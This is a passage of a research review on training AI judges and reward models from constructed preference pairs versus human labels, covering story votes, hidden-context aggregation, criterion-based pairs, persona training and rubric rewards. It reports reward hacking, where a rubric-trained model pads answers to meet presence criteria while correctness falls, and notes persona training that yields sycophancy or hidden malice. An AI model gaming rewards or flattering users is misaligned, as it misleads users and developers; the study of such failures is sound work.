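Votes depend on more than quality, so the team chose its pairs carefully. Every story needed at least ten votes, and the two totals had to differ clearly. The winner had to be the story posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. The team then removed pairs until winners were longer than losers about as often as they were shorter. This selection mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model reached only 65 per cent when trained on 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time, and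 70 per cent with over a million that were not controlled for length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, agreed with the forum's votes 73 per cent of the time. The best models trained on the forum's pairs reached 78 per cent, while small open models without that training scored 56 to 60 per cent. *EnGRICH* (2026) notes that the released set includes repeated comparisons, so these figures are a little less precise than the size of the test suggests. They also reflect the taste of one forum, where humour and twists do well.

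Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected turn or a clever joke, while many losers felt dry or were hard to follow. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these flaws didn't generally distinguish losers from winners. This is a problem for any method that makes a story worse by inserting mistakes, because mistakes were not usually why these readers preferred another story.

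In this test, a judge trained to name the winner directly scored 78 per cent, but a version that first wrote reasoning learned from GPT-4.1 scored 72. Results from *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, also conflict with the conclusion in *Beyond Correctness*. One leading reward model that only gives scores did slightly better on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7 per cent against 65.9), while a model that generates its assessment did worse on writing (62.4 against 65.7). Reasoning may help when it identifies what readers care about. In *LitBench*, judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot.

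### Constructed pairs for stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that constructed pairs can teach a model something about fiction. In *StoryAlign*, they trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories from four sources.

In about 30,000 pairs, the chosen story was written by a person and the rejected one was a language model's rewrite of it. The model's instructions limited the change, for example to the ending, so that the result stayed readable but had a flaw in style, tone or logic. For about 10,000 more pairs, two models continued the same opening, and the chosen continuation came from the one that could see how the human author had continued it. About 6,000 other pairs compared human stories by how many readers they had attracted. In the remaining pairs, which made up more than half of the total, a language model chose the winner.

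The first two recipes avoid part of the labelling problem by starting from a person's writing. If an author has already written a good ending, the model only has to make it worse, and nobody has to write a rule for what makes an ending good. The label is still correct only if the rewrite is worse than the original, and some rewrites may improve a weak story. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples for each recipe.

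In the test, a model must pick the preferred story from four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3 per cent. Training on the new data raised the score of a reward model based on Qwen3-8B from 53.5 to 75.0 per cent overall, and from 53.1 to 78.8 per cent on stories that differed mainly in creativity. A version based on Llama improved from 24.3 to 61.4 per cent.

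Gains that large are unlikely to come from catching errors alone. But they can't be attributed entirely to the rewrites, because the training mixed all four kinds of pair. The test labels began as votes by four language models. People then checked those votes, or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly. Language models also labelled more than half of the training pairs, so some of the improvement may come from matching language models' preferences more closely.

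Authorship is another possible confounder. In early trials, training on pairs of human and AI stories went quickly but gave poor results, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the large gap in quality and to surface differences. The rewritten pairs reduce those differences but still pair a person's text with a model's.

This matters because an untrained judge may start with the opposite bias. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of 11 aspects of creativity (authenticity and elaboration), and both differences favoured the AI stories. The AI judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects and strongly favoured the AI stories, although neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story. Training a judge on pairs in which the human story wins would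 push against that bias, but might overcorrect it.

Professional labels do not make the task easy either. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had screenwriters choose between the two stories in each of more than 4,000 pairs, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the same pairs in both orders. Gemini agreed with the screenwriters in both orders on only about 1,400 pairs, or at most 35 per cent. Random verdicts would have agreed in both orders 25 per cent of the time.

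A filter like the Self-Taught Evaluator's, applied to one judgment in each order, would have discarded the other 2,600 or more pairs, and with them most of what the model could learn from the screenwriters. The team instead used those pairs for reinforcement learning, along with pairs on which several models agreed. The finished judge matched human choices 68 per cent of the time.

A judge can also be consistent about creative quality without sharing people's view of it. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs, each read by one reviewer. The judge and reviewers agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 63.3 per cent of pairs, but on which was better creative writing in only 40.0 per cent. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.544 for instructions and 0.078 for creative quality.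 Yet when the order of the texts was swapped, the judge kept the same verdict more often on creative quality (83.3 per cent) than on instructions (76.7 per cent). The sample is small, but inconsistency in the judge cannot explain its low agreement with reviewers on creative quality.

### When no verdict suits everyone

Better training cannot remove disagreement that comes from differences in readers' tastes. A label for taste has to reflect somebody's preferences, but the label on a constructed pair comes from how the pair was made. It therefore cannot record whether some people preferred the other answer, or how many did.

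Suppose a family asks for a eulogy. Version A is full of jokes about the dead man's driving, and version B is plain and affectionate. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, a judge that always gives the same verdict can match at most 60 per cent of their votes, however good it is at assessing eulogies. If the test counts only the majority's choice as correct, the same judge can score 100 per cent. A score of 60 per cent against individual votes could therefore come from a judge that always picks the version most people prefer, or from one that makes many mistakes on easier pairs.

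The majority's choice may also be the worse one to give people. Say that the 60 per cent rate A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, because they enjoy the jokes but would be happy with either. The other 40 per cent find the jokes unbearable and rate A at 0 and B at 1.0. The average ratings are

A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94

A wins the vote, but B has a much higher average. Comparing averages assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which may not be true. Counting votes also involves a decision about whose feelings count and by how much, because it gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one.

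Ordinary preference training combines people's differing preferences by a rule that nobody chose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice. They prove that a reward model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others.

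If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the answer with the most wins must get the highest Bradley–Terry score. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

With only two eulogies, this gives the same result as a vote. If we add a stiff, formal version C, the 60 per cent rank the three A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

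| Eulogy | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A, with jokes | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 1.2 |
| B, affectionate | 0.4 over A, 1.0 over C | 1.4 |
| C, formal | 0.4 over A, 0 over B | 0.4 |

B now comes first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives B a 58 per cent chance of beating A, although 60 per cent of people prefer A. If C were instead a speech about the wrong person, which everyone ranked last, the counts would be 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B, and A would come first again. People's opinions of A and B are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the data.

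Constructed pairs usually resemble the example of the speech about the wrong person. Everyone prefers A to its corrupted version and B to its corrupted version, but no pair compares A with B, so the judge gets no evidence that 40 per cent of people can't stand the jokes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so that a wide range can indicate disagreement. This works only if the data contains conflicting choices. If a method of constructing pairs always labels the joking version as worse, the model has no conflict to detect.

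### Recording who prefers what

Some data sets keep the information that a single label discards. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their answers to a questionnaire about their backgrounds and views. Researchers can use it to check whether a judge that agrees with the average participant also agrees with people in a particular country or age group.

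Community Alignment (2025), led by researchers at Meta, is a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Its developers found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Asking a more varied group of people to choose is therefore not enough, because the answer some of them want may not be among the choices, so the developers prompted models for deliberately different answers. Constructed pairs have the same limit when one model writes both sides in its usual manner. Adding thousands of such pairs may never produce the style that a minority of users would choose.

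A cheaper substitute is to have a model score answers as different people would. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, told a large Llama model to score answers as 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. They then trained a small model to predict these scores from the verdicts of ten judges, each with its own criterion. The small model explained 58 per cent of the variation in the characters' scores, compared with 50 per cent for a simple average of the ten judges.

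Prediction improved to about 70 per cent when the target was the average of all 14 characters, but averaging hides the differences between them. For single characters, the figure ranged from 44 per cent for the child to 69 per cent for the student. The set-up is useful for testing ways to combine judges. Developers can't use it to learn what children want or how many users share the professor's taste, because the Llama model generated the characters' preferences and the researchers chose the number of characters.

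### Judges fitted to one person

If people disagree, a judge could try to predict one person's choices. In *SenseJudge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for three annotators without training the judge further. They took ten labelled pairs from each of eight categories, such as creative writing, code and translation. For each pair, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a statement of why the annotator might have preferred the chosen answer. They then tried combinations of these statements and kept the set that best reproduced the annotator's choices. For a new pair, the judge gives one verdict under each statement in the set, and the majority verdict is final.

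With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 70.7 per cent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which had no information about the annotators, reached 64.0 and 66.6 per cent. When the aim is to match a particular person, a few dozen choices may therefore help more than a larger model.

Taste does not explain all of the gain, which was 15.5 points for code and 13.9 for logic, where answers are often right or wrong, but only 6.4 for creative writing. The statements may have led the judge to check things it would otherwise have skipped, and a majority vote over several verdicts may be more reliable than a single verdict. A judge can be said to have learned someone's taste only if it predicts that person better than it predicts the other annotators. Reweighting traits, as in JudgeProfile, would need the same test.

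Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, report a larger improvement in predicting the verdicts of individual literary experts. Their data contain 48 stories, with three expert verdicts on each of five questions about creativity, such as whether the story's form is original. They trained one model to estimate how much an expert's written explanation would change its assessment of a story, then gave that estimate to a second model that predicted the expert's verdict. For the largest model, agreement with the experts rose from 0.168 to 0.429, where 0 is again the level expected by chance.

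This result may overstate how well the system predicts an expert's verdict. The formula for the estimate includes the expert's explanation of the verdict that the model is supposed to predict, and an explanation such as "the plot is a cliché" nearly reveals that verdict. In the description of how the finished system works, the only inputs mentioned are the story and the question, which doesn't match the formula. If explanations did enter the test, the system would be reading the expert's opinion rather than predicting it. The comparison with GPT-5, which did worse, is also uneven, because GPT-5 saw only one example of each expert's judgments.

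### Whether people's answers are a sound standard

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often lack the preferences a judge is supposed to learn. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many form a view only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Two people who value the same things may also disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

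The team looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful requests are, by finding cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They counted ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings were inconsistent in 20 per cent of the PRISM cases and 36 per cent of the PluriHarms cases.

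One PRISM participant saw the same greeting answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on different occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and scored a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and reply were identical but the scores differed. They classed 25 as answers with no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, and only one as a genuine but unsettled view. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the results don't mean that most human ratings lack a real preference. Ratings on a 100-point scale may also vary more than choices between two answers. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 might still reliably prefer it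 to a rude one.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so the inconsistency was not random noise that would cancel out. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The filtered verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Selecting for consistency could therefore favour strict annotators, whether or not they are more thoughtful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

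These findings are a good reason not to count every disagreement with a human label as the judge's mistake. They also weaken any claim that constructed pairs failed just because a judge's agreement with people stayed low. But they don't justify replacing people's answers with constructed labels on questions of taste. A recipe that always marks the joking eulogy as worse would pass every consistency test, because it gives the same label each time however the question is worded, but the developer still couldn't learn from those labels what the family wants.

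Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be most stable where one answer is clearly better, which is also where it is safest to assign labels by construction. People's answers on harm, tone and literary taste need more checking, and a developer can do part of this by asking the same person again. But repeating the procedure that constructs a response pair can't show whether anyone holds the preference it assigns.

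## Supplying the missing signal: written criteria, small sets of human labels and tests by dimension

No method of constructing pairs can determine how warm or cautious a reply should be, so someone has to decide that and pass the decision on to the judge. They can write down the standard and build pairs based on it, or compare a few hundred answers themselves and adjust the judge to match their choices. Either way, they must test the quality they care about separately, because an overall score can rise while that quality gets worse.

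### Pairs built around a written criterion

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* is the most careful version of the approach that uses written criteria. It starts from a criterion such as "cite primary sources". A model writes up to ten realistic requests for which the criterion should matter, without quoting it. Models of several sizes then write 20 answers to each request, so that only some of the answers meet the criterion.

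DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, gives every answer two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it meets the criterion and one for overall quality, which the model rates without seeing the criterion. Each score is the median of three ratings. Answers that score above 7 on the criterion go into a group that meets it, those below 7 go into a group that violates it, and those at exactly 7 are excluded.

The next step checks whether the criterion makes any difference to this request. It compares the blind scores of the two groups, using a standard measure of effect size:

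d = (mean blind score of the group that meets the criterion − mean blind score of the group that violates it) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose four answers that cite primary sources get blind scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and four without such citations get 6, 7, 7 and 8. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.82, so d is 1/0.82, or 1.22. The method keeps requests with a d between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that citing sources barely affects quality, as when the user wants a poem. A higher value suggests that the difference is too obvious to learn much from, or that it is a fluke caused by having few scores.

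A useful request can still yield a misleading pair, since the answer that cites its sources may also be far better written. The last filter therefore compares the two gaps within each pair:

attribution ratio = gap on the criterion / the larger of the criterion gap and the blind gap

In one published pair, the user wants several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion is whether the alternatives are varied. The chosen list scored 9 on the criterion and 10 blind, and the rejected list scored 5 and 9. The gaps are 4 on the criterion and 1 blind, and dividing the criterion gap by the larger of the two gives a ratio of 4/4, or 1. An invented pair with criterion scores of 8 and 6 and blind scores of 9 and 5 would have a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5. The method drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6, so it would drop this one, because something other than the criterion probably accounts for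 much of the difference in quality.

A ratio of 1 shows only that the blind gap is no larger than the criterion gap. It does not rule out a confounder. The chosen list of thank-yous is about twice as long as the rejected one, so the blind judge's one-point preference could come from length, variety or both.

The blind score improves on the earlier recipes for tone and caution, because they didn't include a check on whether another warning improved a particular reply. But the check depends on what the blind judge already rewards. If DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't score a reply to an anxious driver higher for warmth, d stays below 0.5 and the pairs about warmth are dropped.

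The method also drops every pair in which the answer that meets the criterion has the lower blind score. A criterion such as "warn the user about risks" can therefore never produce a pair in which the warnings go too far. A developer would need another criterion against excessive warnings. The effect-size filter might then keep the first criterion for questions about chest pain and the second for questions about headaches, provided the blind judge can tell the two situations apart. The study leaves open what to do when criteria conflict.

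### Gains over human-labelled pairs

The study used DPO and the finished pairs to train models that answer requests. It compared 20,000 of its general pairs with 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a newer collection of human preferences from the makers of HelpSteer2. Each cell gives the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then that of a 14-billion-parameter one.

| Test | Before training | 35,000 human-labelled pairs | 20,000 criterion-based pairs |
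|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.3 / 85.4 | 84.5 / 85.0 | 86.3 / 87.4 |
| IFBench (harder precise instructions) | 25.7 / 27.7 | 32.3 / 34.7 | 35.0 / 38.3 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 57.0 / 63.2 | 66.5 / 71.2 | 68.6 / 72.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 / 70.4 | 59.0 / 68.1 | 74.5 / 79.7 |

The criterion-based pairs did better in all eight comparisons, though in a single training run. Most leads were one to four points, but those in creative writing were 15.6 and 11.5. These larger leads suggest that written criteria can teach style, but they may partly reflect a closer match to what model judges score highly, since model judges score both open-ended tests and a model judge also selected the training pairs.

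The answers in the two sets also came from different models. Fine-tuning on stronger models' answers slightly lowered the smaller model's score on IFBench, so it did not explain the gain there. On the same test, random pairs from the method's own pool of answers gave 29.7, pairs selected by only one of the two scores gave 31.0 to 31.7, and the full method gave 35.0, so the filters helped with following instructions. The study reports no such breakdown for creative writing, the result that matters most here.

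The general criteria also reflected human judgement, because an automatic method had extracted them from HelpSteer3's human-labelled pairs. The comparison shows that developers can get more out of human labels by turning them into criteria, but not that they can do without the labels.

The legal pairs come closer to that. The study built 6,158 pairs from 2,019 provisions in six Chinese statutes, without using any human preferences. With these pairs, the smaller model's score on PLawBench, a test of legal practice, rose from 41.3 to 47.9, compared with 44.9 with the human-labelled general pairs. Lawmakers had already decided what a correct legal answer must respect, but no statute covers how to console a stranger.

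Careful filtering also cancels much of the saving over human labels. For the medical pairs, the study estimates that generating nearly 900,000 answers and 5.4 million scores cost $1,600 to $1,900, and about 2,000 pairs survived filtering. That comes to 80 to 95 cents a pair, close to Lambert's lower figure for a human comparison. The study did not train a judge, so it is unclear whether a judge would learn as much from these pairs as the answering models did.

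### Tone from ten written traits

Where no outside standard exists, a developer can write one. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) does this for tone. It defines 11 personas, including humorous, nonchalant, loving and sycophantic ones, each with about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona, for example, may tease the user gently as long as it stays respectful.

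The chosen answers came from a large model, GLM 4.5 Air, which read the statements and answered requests in character. The rejected answers came from the small model being trained, which answered the same requests without the statements. After DPO on these pairs, the team fine-tuned the small model on 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked with a copy of itself.

Training changed the manner of the answers more than their content. When asked where to buy steroids, a Llama model refused both before and after training, but the trained versions refused with sarcasm, concern or a metaphor about rivers and stone, depending on the persona.

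To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it, then had GLM 4.5 Air identify the chosen trait from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The rankings of three small models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the written traits had largely replaced the models' original differences in which traits they favoured.

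Labels set by how response pairs are constructed can evidently train a model to adopt a chosen tone. They work equally well for bad choices, since the same steps produced a flatterer and a persona that hides malice in helpful advice. The method lets a developer control tone but doesn't show which tone users would want.

GLM wrote every chosen answer and the small model wrote every rejected one, so a judge trained on these pairs could learn to recognise GLM's writing instead of the trait. Having one model write both answers from opposed prompts, as RLCD does, would reduce that risk. None of the rejected answers overdoes the trait, so the pairs also don't teach the judge when an answer has too many jokes, for example in a reply about a funeral.

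### What lists of criteria reward

Developers also use criteria as a reward. A judge checks an answer against a weighted list of criteria, often called a rubric, and the reward is the total weight of the items the answer satisfies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before this training.

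The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the medical lists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without them. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in what the lists contain. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking whether statements were true or to penalising unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

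The imbalance is understandable, because a writer can list the facts that an answer about fever should contain but not every way it might ramble, mislead or patronise. In HealthBench, whose criteria doctors wrote, 76.1 per cent of the weight also rewards including something. For caution, such a list has the same gap as pairs made by removing warnings, because it rewards including a disclaimer but seldom penalises having too many. The evidence on cause is only a correlation, since nobody in this study rebalanced a list and trained on it again.

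A weak judge is more likely to credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected grew from 39 to 65 per cent. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Across all the training runs, about a third of the mistakes came from accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

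### When the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to adding up points. Its medical experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Coverage, the share of points earned on detailed lists for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, which is whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It was measured with criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which is that advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

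An invented checklist shows how adding up item scores can lead to this. For a user with chest pain, the list has five items of equal weight: call an ambulance, don't drive yourself, improve your diet, take more exercise, and book a check-up later. A short reply that covers the two urgent items scores 0.4. A long reply that says not to drive, then discusses diet and exercise, scores 0.6 without mentioning an ambulance.

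Suppose the items now count only when their whole group is complete, with the two urgent items in one group and the other three in another. The short reply still scores 0.4, because it completes the urgent group. The long reply completes neither group and scores 0. But if it added the check-up, it would complete the second group and return to 0.6. Grouping makes it harder for some items to make up for missing ones, but doesn't prevent it.

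The results of the experiment were much the same. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7, and rewriting the groups with explicit conditions for failure raised it to 36.8. Cutting the answers' length by 42 per cent raised it only to 27.1. Even the best of these versions left about 60 per cent of the loss.

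The damage depends on the subject. Under simple addition, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. Two model judges that were given no criteria preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every pair. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why, but suggests that a writing model may work new material into a text, whereas a medical model adds it at the end. The writing result is encouraging for criteria about style, although models did all the scoring.

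These experiments concern rewards for models that write answers, but a judge that compares two answers by checking them against a list has the same weakness. A developer who writes criteria for tone should therefore include ways of overdoing it, and should compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who haven't seen the list. The revised criteria in *Chasing the Tail* rarely mentioned tone, so a model asked to write the list may well leave tone out.

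### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

Many people can tell which of two condolence letters they would rather receive but cannot say why. For such preferences, a set of their choices is more useful than a written rule, and Cao and colleagues' JudgeProfile framework suggests that the set can be small.

Testing by dimension shows whether a judge detects a trait, such as warmth, separately from how much the trait counts in its verdict. Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of trait comparisons. For example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts and split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

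Different priorities would explain such splits, and Cao and colleagues found direct evidence of them. In cases where two judges gave consistent verdicts on at least 20 of the same traits and agreed on every one, the judges still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time.

To estimate a judge's priorities, the team fitted one weight for each of the 87 traits:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

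Here b is a constant, each d records which answer has more of a trait, and each w is that trait's weight. This extends the earlier two-weight scoring model to 87 weights. Once the judge has recorded its trait verdicts, a developer can fit new weights to people's choices without changing those verdicts.

Suppose reply A to a worried customer is warmer and reply B is more complete. For each trait, d is 1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does, and b is set to zero. If warmth has a weight of 0.2 and completeness 0.8, the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and A wins with a probability of 0.35. If weights based on the customers' own choices are 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for completeness, the sum is 0.4 and the probability rises to 0.60, although the judge's assessment of each trait is unchanged.

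Refitting the weights this way raised average agreement with the existing labels from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent. For four of the 21 judges, the team also varied the number of labels and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Judge | Unchanged | New weights, 32 labels per data set | New weights, 256 labels per data set | Fine-tuning, 256 labels per data set | New weights, all labels | Fine-tuning, all labels |
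|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

With 256 of the roughly 2,000 labels in each data set, new weights achieved between about half and five-sixths of the gain available from all the labels. Fine-tuning on so few labels helped little or did harm, probably because one bit per pair is too little information to determine which of a model's many tendencies to change. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better than the new weights for three of the four judges. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, 256 labels cost about $330.

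Using the result takes more calls to the judge than an ordinary verdict, because asking about 87 traits in both orders requires 174 calls for every pair. Six well-chosen traits were only 0.6 to 1.4 points less accurate than all 87. The team picked those six using all the training labels, so somebody with only 256 labels might pick worse ones.

### What new weights could do for a label-free judge

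Training on constructed pairs can reduce the influence of tone on a judge's choices without changing how the judge treats tone, as the example with two weights showed. If the trained judge can still tell which reply is warmer, a few hundred human choices might restore the influence that tone lost during training on relevance, without retraining the model.

JudgeProfile does not establish this, because its judges were general language models. Most had presumably learned from human preferences, and none had been trained only on constructed pairs. After five rounds of learning to spot answers to the wrong question, a judge may be worse at noticing warmth, and weights can't recover a trait it no longer detects. A developer can check for this by asking the seed model and the trained judge the same questions about traits and comparing their answers with people's.

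Judges also agree less about factual traits. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2 per cent of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent for harmfulness. Both factual traits strongly affect the verdict, so new weights won't settle disputes that come from misreading the facts.

A single set of weights also cannot express the best amount of a trait. If hedging has a positive weight, the more hedged answer gains on every request in the data set, whether the user has chest pain or a headache. A trait such as "well-calibrated confidence" avoids the problem in principle, but the judge must then identify the right amount of confidence before it can compare the answers, and whether it can do so is in doubt. Cao and colleagues suggest weights that depend on the request, which would take more labels to fit.

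People labeled nine of the 17 data sets, and the labels for the rest came from AI models or benchmark rules. On RM-Bench, several reweighted judges matched the labels almost perfectly because clear differences in style revealed the preferred response. Reweighting can pick up a confounder, just as training can. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

### Mixing human labels into the training pairs

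A simpler idea is to train on both human comparisons and constructed pairs. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Self-Taught Evaluator, mixing their pairs with HelpSteer2 in different proportions for one round of training.

| Constructed pairs to human-labelled pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Constructed only | 83.5 |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8 |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3 |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7 |
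| Human-labelled only | 85.6 |

The best mixtures beat human labels alone by 0.2 points, and the scores rise and fall with no clear relation to the proportions, so the gain looks more like noise than a benefit. Fine-tuning a judge on HelpSteer2 first and using it to write the judgments for later rounds also gave no clear advantage over starting without labels.

Human labels may add more than training on HelpSteer2 and testing on RewardBench can show. HelpSteer2 covers ordinary requests, so most of its labels probably reflect accuracy and completeness, which constructed pairs already teach to some extent. RewardBench scores would barely change if a judge got better at assessing tone. A fairer test would train the judge on human labels for pairs that differ only in tone, then measure how well it assesses tone.

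### A test for one quality

Such a test should change only one quality, but any edit also changes the wording, and a judge may react to that. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a control for this, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

Their benchmark compares research proposals written by language models. Each proposal has six parts, including the measurement that will decide the matter and the result that would prove the idea wrong. For 20 cases, the team damaged one of three parts in a subtle, natural-looking way. They also made a *sham edit*, a rewrite of the same part in a matching style that did it no harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original with each version in both orders and could call a tie. The result for each part is

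adjusted preference = P(original beats the damaged version) − P(original beats the sham edit)

where each P is a share of all comparisons, ties included. A value of zero means that the judge treats real damage no differently from a harmless rewrite.

This judge preferred the original every time when the damage was obvious, so a test limited to obvious damage would have made the judge look flawless. When the damage was subtle, its adjusted preference for the original was 0.55 for the link to earlier research, 0.78 for the measurement and 0.54 for the result that would disprove the idea. All comparisons with sham edits were ties, so rewording alone did not sway this judge.

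Subtle damage is hard to produce. The team had to replace material in eight of the 20 cases, and two independent checks agreed in only 65.6 per cent of judgments on which part had been damaged. With 20 cases, each result is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.

The same design would work for tone. Suppose an airline has cancelled a user's flight home for a funeral, and people agree that the original reply has the right tone.

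| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Original | "I'm sorry, that's terrible timing. There are two seats on tomorrow's 7.40 flight." |
| Sham edit | "That's awful timing, I'm sorry. Tomorrow's 7.40 flight has two seats." |
| Too cold | "Flight cancelled. There are two seats on tomorrow's 7.40 flight." |
| Too effusive | "I'm utterly heartbroken and can't begin to imagine your pain. There are two seats on tomorrow's 7.40 flight." |

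All four versions contain the same useful fact. Several people should confirm that the cold and effusive versions are worse than the original and that the sham edit is about as good. Otherwise, the test would repeat the fault of the training pairs by relying on the developer's guess instead of human labels.

The next table gives invented results for three judges, as the share of comparisons that the original wins.

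| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the cold version | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Against the effusive version | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Against the sham edit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Adjusted preference, cold | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted preference, effusive | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

All three judges look equally good if the developer tests only the cold replies and skips the control. Judge A detects both faults. Judge B gives the original no advantage over an effusive reply, as expected from training on pairs that always reward more warmth. Judge C mostly prefers the original to any rewrite, perhaps because it responds to the style of the model that wrote the original. Averaging the two kinds of fault would give judge B a respectable 0.30 and hide its failure on effusive replies.

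The formula counts only the original's wins, so it can't distinguish a judge that favors rewrites regardless of quality from one that rates the original and the sham edit as tied. In both cases the original never beats the sham edit, and the second term is zero. A developer should therefore also report how often the sham edit wins. The sham edit never won in *What Proves You Wrong*.

Showing each pair in both orders matters even with a strong judge. In that benchmark's main comparison, 250 of 1,200 pairs produced a different winner or a tie when the order changed. Allowing ties also matters, because a judge forced to choose between the original and a good sham edit can only guess.

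### How many pairs a test needs

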